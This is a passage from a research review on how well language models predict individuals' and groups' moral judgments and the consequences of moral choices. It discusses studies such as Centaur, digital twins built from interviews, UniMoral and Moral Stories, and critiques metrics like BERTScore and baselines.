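Centaur scored 0.44 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. At these scores, the models typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively.

Most of these experiments concerned gambling, memory and learning. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six types of task outside its training data, including moral decision-making, and report that it predicted behaviour well in all of them. They say Centaur can predict behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. Schröder and colleagues dispute this, and their results with reworded moral acts are a counterexample, although they tested predictions of average ratings rather than of individuals' ratings. *Taming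 the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that interpreting a fine-tuned model's scores requires examining its training data closely.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on personality questions, economic games and other non-moral tasks. Centaur ranked second at matching the distribution of people's answers but 18th at predicting individual answers. The two goals can conflict. On a question that splits people 60/40, always predicting the majority answer is right 60% of the time, but varying the predictions to match the split is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

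The best accuracy on personality questions was 32.4% when models received only a person's demographics (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 49.0% when they received all the person's other answers (Claude Opus 5). Both models are from 2026.

### Interviews with a thousand people

Researchers call a model that imitates one real person a digital twin. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of the information that goes into such twins. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

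In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 took the role of each participant and answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The questions cover personal facts as well as opinions on matters such as the death penalty and school prayer. The input to the survey-based simulations never included the participant's answer to the question being predicted.

The participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. The third column of the table divides each accuracy by that figure. The last column shows how much of the distance between the most common answer and people's own consistency each prediction covers:

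| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy relative to own consistency | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Dividing by consistency raises the figure for interviews to 87%, close to the 85% from the earlier analysis with GPT-4o. But always giving the most common answer gets 75%, so the last column is a better measure of how much a model learned about each person. On that measure, a self-description is almost no help and an interview gets the model halfway.

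A model's accuracy can also exceed people's consistency. Someone who answers yes 90% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. A very good model could therefore score above 100% on the relative scale.

When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

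*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported less promising results. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers, and they were only modestly more accurate than answers from the same model without personal information. The two studies used different participants and questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

### Moral attitudes and moral behaviour

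The interviews contained less about people's moral views than about their circumstances. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check the transcripts of 200 participants for answers to the survey questions. It found stated or implied answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. Participants had answered just 1% of the attitude questions outright. For the rest, the model had to infer the answer, for example by predicting a view on the death penalty from someone's description of themselves as very liberal.

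Other survey answers were more useful than interviews for predicting responses in the sections on attitudes. Someone's opinions on other issues may therefore be a better guide to their moral views than their life story. Researchers who want to predict moral choices could ask a few well-chosen moral questions instead of recording a long interview.

Neither demographics nor interviews and surveys helped the model predict people's choices in economic games, such as how much money to share or whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.27 when it used demographics and 0.29 when it used interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions.

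One of the experiments tested whether dehumanising people makes others more willing to harm them. The human participants showed no significant effect. Simulations based on demographics or self-descriptions showed a significant increase in willingness to harm, and those based on survey answers showed a significant decrease. Only the simulations that used interviews, with or without the survey answers, matched the participants in showing no significant effect. A simulation that predicts survey answers well can therefore still get a moral experiment wrong, though a single experiment can't establish that interviews generally prevent such errors.

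### Poor use of the cues, or uninformative cues?

A model may predict a person's choices poorly because it fails to use the information it has about that person, or because that information has little to do with the choice. Training the model on other people's answers helps to distinguish these explanations, because the model can then learn how such information relates to the answers.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' demographics and answers, then tested it on people it hadn't seen. It was 62.2% accurate, only 2.9 percentage points better than always giving the most common answer. Demographics therefore seem to be little help in predicting an individual's answer, even when a model has the chance to learn the connection.

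Short cues are uninformative for predicting answers to survey questions, but interviews and survey answers are much more informative. Given both interviews and survey answers, Qwen scored 69.0% before training and 75.2% after it, so the untrained model had missed some useful information. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.8% without that training, so on survey questions strong models already use most of the information that trained models can extract from long cues.

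Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on nearly 650,000 examples of human behaviour. This improved the models' match to the distribution of answers by 46% to 63%, but their individual predictions by only 4% to 12%. The difference may arise because the cues contain little information about each person, or because the training taught the models more about common answers than about how to use the cues.

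Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on moral dilemmas. It would need several hundred people to answer the same dilemmas twice and to provide the cues, such as their moral foundations scores. Researchers would then compare a prompted model with one trained on other participants' cues and choices. Suppose the most common answer is right for 60% of people, and people repeat their own answer 80% of the time. These invented results would support different explanations:

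| Prompted model, given value scores | Trained model, given value scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 63% | The scores say little about the choice |
| 62% | 75% | The prompted model uses the scores badly |

The trained model could also score low because it had too few training examples, so the researchers should check whether adding participants raises its score. They should also give the prompted model another person's scores. If its accuracy doesn't fall, it isn't using the scores to distinguish between people. UniMoral can't support this test in its current form because only three people answered each dilemma in each language.

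### Comparing countries

Demographic information that poorly predicts one person's views may still predict a group's average. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models with two international surveys. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 behaviours are, including divorce, bribery and euthanasia. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, people in 39 countries judged eight moral issues.

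For open-weight models, the researchers measured whether a sentence such as "In [country], divorce is always justifiable" was more probable than its opposite. They asked OpenAI's models for a rating from −1 to 1. These are some of the correlations between the models' scores and the national averages:

| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
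| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.33 | −0.60 |

These correlations reflect differences between issues as well as differences between countries. Suppose people in one country give theft an average rating of −0.9 and divorce 0.6, while people in another give them −0.8 and 0.3. A model that gives both countries the same ratings, −0.8 for theft and 0.5 for divorce, would have a correlation of 0.99 with these averages despite predicting no difference between the countries. Comparing countries on one issue at a time would be a better test of whether a model predicts how they differ.

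The low scores are just as hard to interpret. A model with no information about moral attitudes should have a correlation of about 0, so Llama 2's −0.60 suggests that the probabilities of those sentences reflect something other than moral attitudes, such as how common the phrases are. Averaged over all the models, the largest errors were on political violence, suicide, theft and bribery. Models have surely learned that most people condemn theft, so the errors may come from how the probabilities were converted into ratings.

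The survey averages may also contain an error. Mohammadi and colleagues recoded missing answers in the World Values Survey as 0, on a scale that starts at 1, and they don't mention removing them before averaging. If the zeros stayed in, countries where many people declined to answer would look stricter than they are.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests whether a model correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups. On European opinion surveys, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were right 82.9% and 80.9% of the time after seeing a few examples. A statistical model based on demographics was right 76.8% of the time, and a model that predicted no difference would have scored 50%. The questions weren't specifically moral, but the result shows that recent models contain a good deal of information about how groups differ.

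### Changing the language of the prompt

Another approach is to ask the question in a group's language without naming the group. Farid and colleagues did this with their 13 open-weight models and compared the predictions with the majority choice of UniMoral participants who spoke that language. The weighted F1 scores were:

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
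| 75 | 63 | 62 | 57 | 47 | 32 |

They argue that translation can't be the main explanation, because native speakers supplied the answers in each language. But the dilemmas were machine-translated, so translation errors could still have lowered the scores. The Hindi score is also close to what a model would get by always choosing the same option. The models may have had trouble with the task in Hindi, in which case the score would be weak evidence of how well the models understand Hindi speakers' morals.

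On a dataset of moral questions originally written in Chinese, the models agreed best with the Chinese annotators when prompted in Russian (51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Prompting in Chinese therefore gave no particular advantage in predicting Chinese moral judgments.

The models' reasoning varied less across languages than their choices did. Farid and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to label the ethical principles in explanations by Qwen3.5-27B. Utilitarian reasoning was most common in every language except Hindi, where the model reasoned most often from duties and rules. Farid and colleagues interpret this as a largely shared way of reasoning that doesn't adapt much to local values. An expert checked the labels on 40 explanations, but only in English and Hindi.

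They also tested whether the models' choices on UniMoral were related to the moral foundations scores of the people who answered each dilemma. Care scores were not significantly related to the choices in any language. Fairness scores were negatively related to them in English and positively in Spanish. No foundation was significantly related to the choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

This is weak evidence that the models' choices don't reflect native speakers' values. Each dilemma's scores came from only three people, and a model given only the dilemma has no information about whether those three care more about fairness than other speakers of the language do. The direction of a relationship is also hard to interpret unless the same option, say the first, is consistently the fairer one. One check would be to run the same analysis on the participants' own choices. If their values don't predict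 their own choices, there is no reason to expect those values to predict a model's.

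## Predicting the consequences of a choice

Participants in UniMoral also described what would follow from the action they chose, and models had to predict that consequence. Such a prediction can be right in three different senses. Suppose a model predicts that if the teacher reports the plagiarism, the university will expel the student:

| Type of consequence | The prediction is right if | How to check it |
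|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Expulsion could reasonably follow from the report | Ask people to judge the prediction |
| Expected | People who consider the case have expulsion in mind | Compare it with what people wrote |
| Actual | The university expels the student | Wait and record what happens |

If most people expect a student to be expelled, but the university usually lets such students rewrite the thesis, both consequences are plausible. "Expulsion" predicts people's beliefs well, but "a rewrite" is the better prediction of what will happen. UniMoral tests expected consequences, while an older dataset, Moral Stories, tests mainly whether consequences are plausible.

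### UniMoral's scores

Kumar and Jurgens gave the same three small models a dilemma and one of its actions, and asked for a brief consequence. The prompt contained no information about the participant. They then compared the model's text with the consequences that participants had written for that dilemma and kept only the highest similarity score. Their main measure was BERTScore, which compares meaning and not just wording. The scores are on a scale with a maximum of 100:

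| Language | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.5 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| Spanish | 68.7 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| Hindi | 67.8 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| Arabic | 71.3 | 69.8 | 64.8 |
| Russian | 67.9 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Chinese | 64.8 | 65.9 | 63.0 |

Two older measures gave much lower scores. BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share, never exceeded 3.3 out of 100. METEOR, which can also match word stems and synonyms, never exceeded 19.1. Both scores were almost zero in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese is written without spaces and the software treated whole sentences as single words.

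Kumar and Jurgens conclude that the models express similar meanings in different words. In the plagiarism example, the participant had mentioned only potential harm to the student. Phi predicted disciplinary action and worse job prospects, Llama predicted a rewritten thesis or academic penalties, and the DeepSeek model predicted that the student might lose the degree. All three predictions are plausible and describe harm to the student. The participant's answer is too vague to show which is best, because almost anything bad that could happen to the student would fit it.

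### How BERTScore works

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed the measure for text that can be correct in many different wordings. For the reference sentence "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second has the same meaning. BERTScore works as follows:

1. A language model splits both sentences into words or parts of words and turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so the same word gets different vectors in different contexts.
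2. The software calculates the cosine similarity between each piece of one sentence and each piece of the other. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction.
3. For recall, it finds the best match in the model's sentence for each piece of the reference and averages these similarities.
4. For precision, it finds the best match in the reference for each piece of the model's sentence and averages those.
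5. It combines the two averages:

BERTScore F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "student harmed" and the model writes "student faces discipline". These are invented similarities:

| | student | faces | discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| student | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| harmed | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The best matches for the two reference words are 0.9 and 0.7, so recall is 0.80. The best matches for the model's three words are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, so precision is about 0.73. The F1 is about 0.77, even though the sentences share only one word.

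Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on machine translation and image captions, where it correlated well with human judgments. In translation, the reference largely determines what a correct answer must mean, but a dilemma can have many plausible consequences with quite different meanings. A sensible prediction, such as that other students will take the rules more seriously, may therefore score lower than a vague sentence about harm.

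### Why 87 may not be a high score

Kumar and Jurgens give no figure for how an unrelated consequence would score, although their chart apparently marks random performance. This matters because BERTScore values usually fall in a narrow range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the measure's developers, reports that scores computed with the large version of the RoBERTa model are often between 0.85 and 0.95. It recommends rescaling them in the same way as a chance-corrected score, with the average score of randomly paired sentences as the baseline. In the note's example, an average of 0.931 on a set of translations falls to 0.576 after rescaling, which implies a baseline of about 0.84. If Kumar and Jurgens used the same model and settings for English, their average of 0.87 would become about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the average for random pairs and 1 is a perfect match.

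They don't name the model behind their scores, but the large gap between English and the other languages suggests they used RoBERTa for English. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues used RoBERTa for English, a Chinese model for Chinese and a multilingual model for other languages. Each combination of language and model has its own baseline, so English's lead of about 17 points over Spanish may come mostly from the measure.

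Even taken at face value, the scores don't fully support Kumar and Jurgens's claim that English, Spanish and Russian are among the best languages on all four tasks. Russian averages 66.7 for consequences, below Arabic and Hindi, which both average about 69.

Several features of the test also make a high score easier to get:

- Keeping the best match is lenient. If an unrelated sentence scores 82, 84 and 85 against three people's answers, its final score is 85.
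- The action often reveals the consequence. In the plagiarism example, the option to report already mentions the risk to the student's future and to the disabled relative. Llama and the DeepSeek model repeated much of this.
- The references may include consequences of the other action. Kumar and Jurgens say that they collected all the consequences written for a dilemma, but don't make clear whether they separated them by action.

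Participants also explained their choice and its consequence in a single answer. If some of these answers mostly justify the choice, a model that predicts the consequence well could lose points for leaving out the reasons.

A better baseline than random sentences would be a consequence of the *other* action in the same dilemma. A sentence about what happens if the teacher stays silent has the same characters and topic as one about reporting. If the sentence about silence scored 86 against people's answers about reporting, a model's score of 87 would show little more than that its sentence was on topic. Researchers could calculate this baseline without new participants.

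But even a high score after these corrections would only show that a model predicts what people *believe* will happen. UniMoral doesn't record outcomes, and its participants made choices in hypothetical cases.

### Moral Stories

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) avoids some of these problems because it had people judge the predicted consequences. Its dataset has 12,000 stories written by 130 crowd workers, nearly all in the United States. Each story has seven sentences: a social norm, a situation, a person's intention, an action that follows the norm, its consequence, an action that breaks the norm, and its consequence. In one story, James wants to tire out his energetic dog. She comes home exhausted if he walks her on a leash, but if he lets her off it, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

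In the first test, Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish an action's consequence from that of the other action in the same story. It was right 88% of the time when given only the action, and 95% when also given the norm, situation and intention. Guessing would score 50%.

RoBERTa may have done this mainly by matching good actions with good consequences. In a separate test, it correctly judged whether an action followed the norm 84% of the time from the action alone, 93% with the context and 99% with the consequence as well. In a 2020 preprint, Emelin and colleagues report 98–99% even when only the consequence was added to the action, and suggest that its positive or negative tone revealed the answer. If tone almost always reveals which action a consequence belongs to, a model that matched them by tone alone would score about 84% without the context and 93% with it. RoBERTa's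 actual scores were only slightly higher.

That shortcut would fail in many real dilemmas. Someone may lose their job after reporting fraud, or be promoted after covering it up. Moral Stories has some such exceptions, including a woman who gets a promotion after breaking a norm, but they are evidently rare.

The second test was to write a consequence. Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google language model with 770 million parameters in the version they used. For 200 test cases, three experienced crowd workers judged whether each consequence could plausibly follow from the action:

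| Source of the consequence | All actions | Norm followed | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, given the action | 72% | 81% | 63% |
| T5, given the action and context | 77% | 85% | 68% |
| T5 with a second model revising its draft | 80% | 87% | 73% |
| Best of ten attempts, chosen by RoBERTa | 84% | 89% | 80% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 95% |

The models did worse when the action broke a norm than when it followed one, while people did almost equally well on both. Emelin and colleagues suggest that most behaviour in the models' training text follows social norms, so the text contains fewer examples of what happens when someone breaks them.

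The results also show that word overlap is a poor measure of plausibility. BLEU was below 3 for every method, and choosing the best of ten attempts lowered it from 2.88 to 2.62 while raising plausibility from 77% to 84%. Kumar and Jurgens are therefore right that a low BLEU score doesn't mean a consequence is bad. But they report no human ratings, so UniMoral's results don't show how often its models wrote plausible consequences.

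Predicting an action's consequence can help a model write a suitable action, even when nobody knows what would really happen. Emelin and colleagues also had models write actions that either followed or broke a given norm. The models' first attempts were correct 66% of the time. Choosing the best of ten raised this to 83%, and revising the action based on its predicted consequence raised it to 89%. These results don't show that the predicted consequences would occur.

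### Testing newer models

The leading models of 2026 are far larger than T5 and would probably write plausible consequences much more reliably. However, one search of the research archive arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that had people judge predicted consequences of moral choices or compared them with recorded outcomes, though such a study may exist elsewhere.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measures how descriptions of consequences influence a model's choices, but does not test whether the model can predict those consequences. Models chose between actions in 100 dilemmas, with and without a description of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same choice both times in 84% of cases. Its agreement with one set of human votes was 77% with the description and 79% without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

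A study of plausible consequences would be fairly easy to run. People could rate how plausible consequences are for UniMoral's dilemmas without knowing whether a model or a participant wrote them. Some of the consequences should be ones written for the other action, to check that raters are paying attention to the choice. A study of expected consequences would need a larger group. For example, 200 people could estimate how likely the student is to be expelled, and researchers could compare their average with the model's prediction.

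For actual consequences, a model would have to make predictions specific enough to check, such as "the university will expel the student within six months", and give each a probability. Researchers could then calculate a Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (predicted probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% prediction that a student will be expelled scores 0.04 if the student is expelled and 0.64 if not. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. A fairer baseline would use how often universities expel students in similar cases, since expulsion is rare and a model could beat 0.25 just by always giving it a low probability. Asking people for the same forecasts would show whether the model predicts outcomes better than they do.

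Follow-up posts on Reddit could provide real outcomes, but UniMoral can't supply them because Kumar and Jurgens removed posts that their writers had edited, often to add an update. Follow-ups may also overrepresent dramatic outcomes. Suppose 20% of disputes end dramatically, and 40% of those people post an update, compared with 10% of everyone else. Half of all updates would then describe dramatic endings (0.08 / 0.16), and a model that predicted the true rate of 20% would look badly wrong. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting people when they first describe a dilemma and contacting everyone again after a fixed time. They should also collect forecasts before the outcomes are known, so that a model can't have learned the answers from its training data.

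Even then, they would see only the outcome of the action each person took. If teachers mostly report students when the evidence is overwhelming, expulsion will be common among reported students, but that doesn't show what would happen if a teacher reported a doubtful case. A model could forecast the recorded outcomes well and still give poor advice about which action to take. One way to test such advice is to compare similar cases before and after a university makes reporting compulsory, because the decision to report would then depend less on how strong the evidence is.
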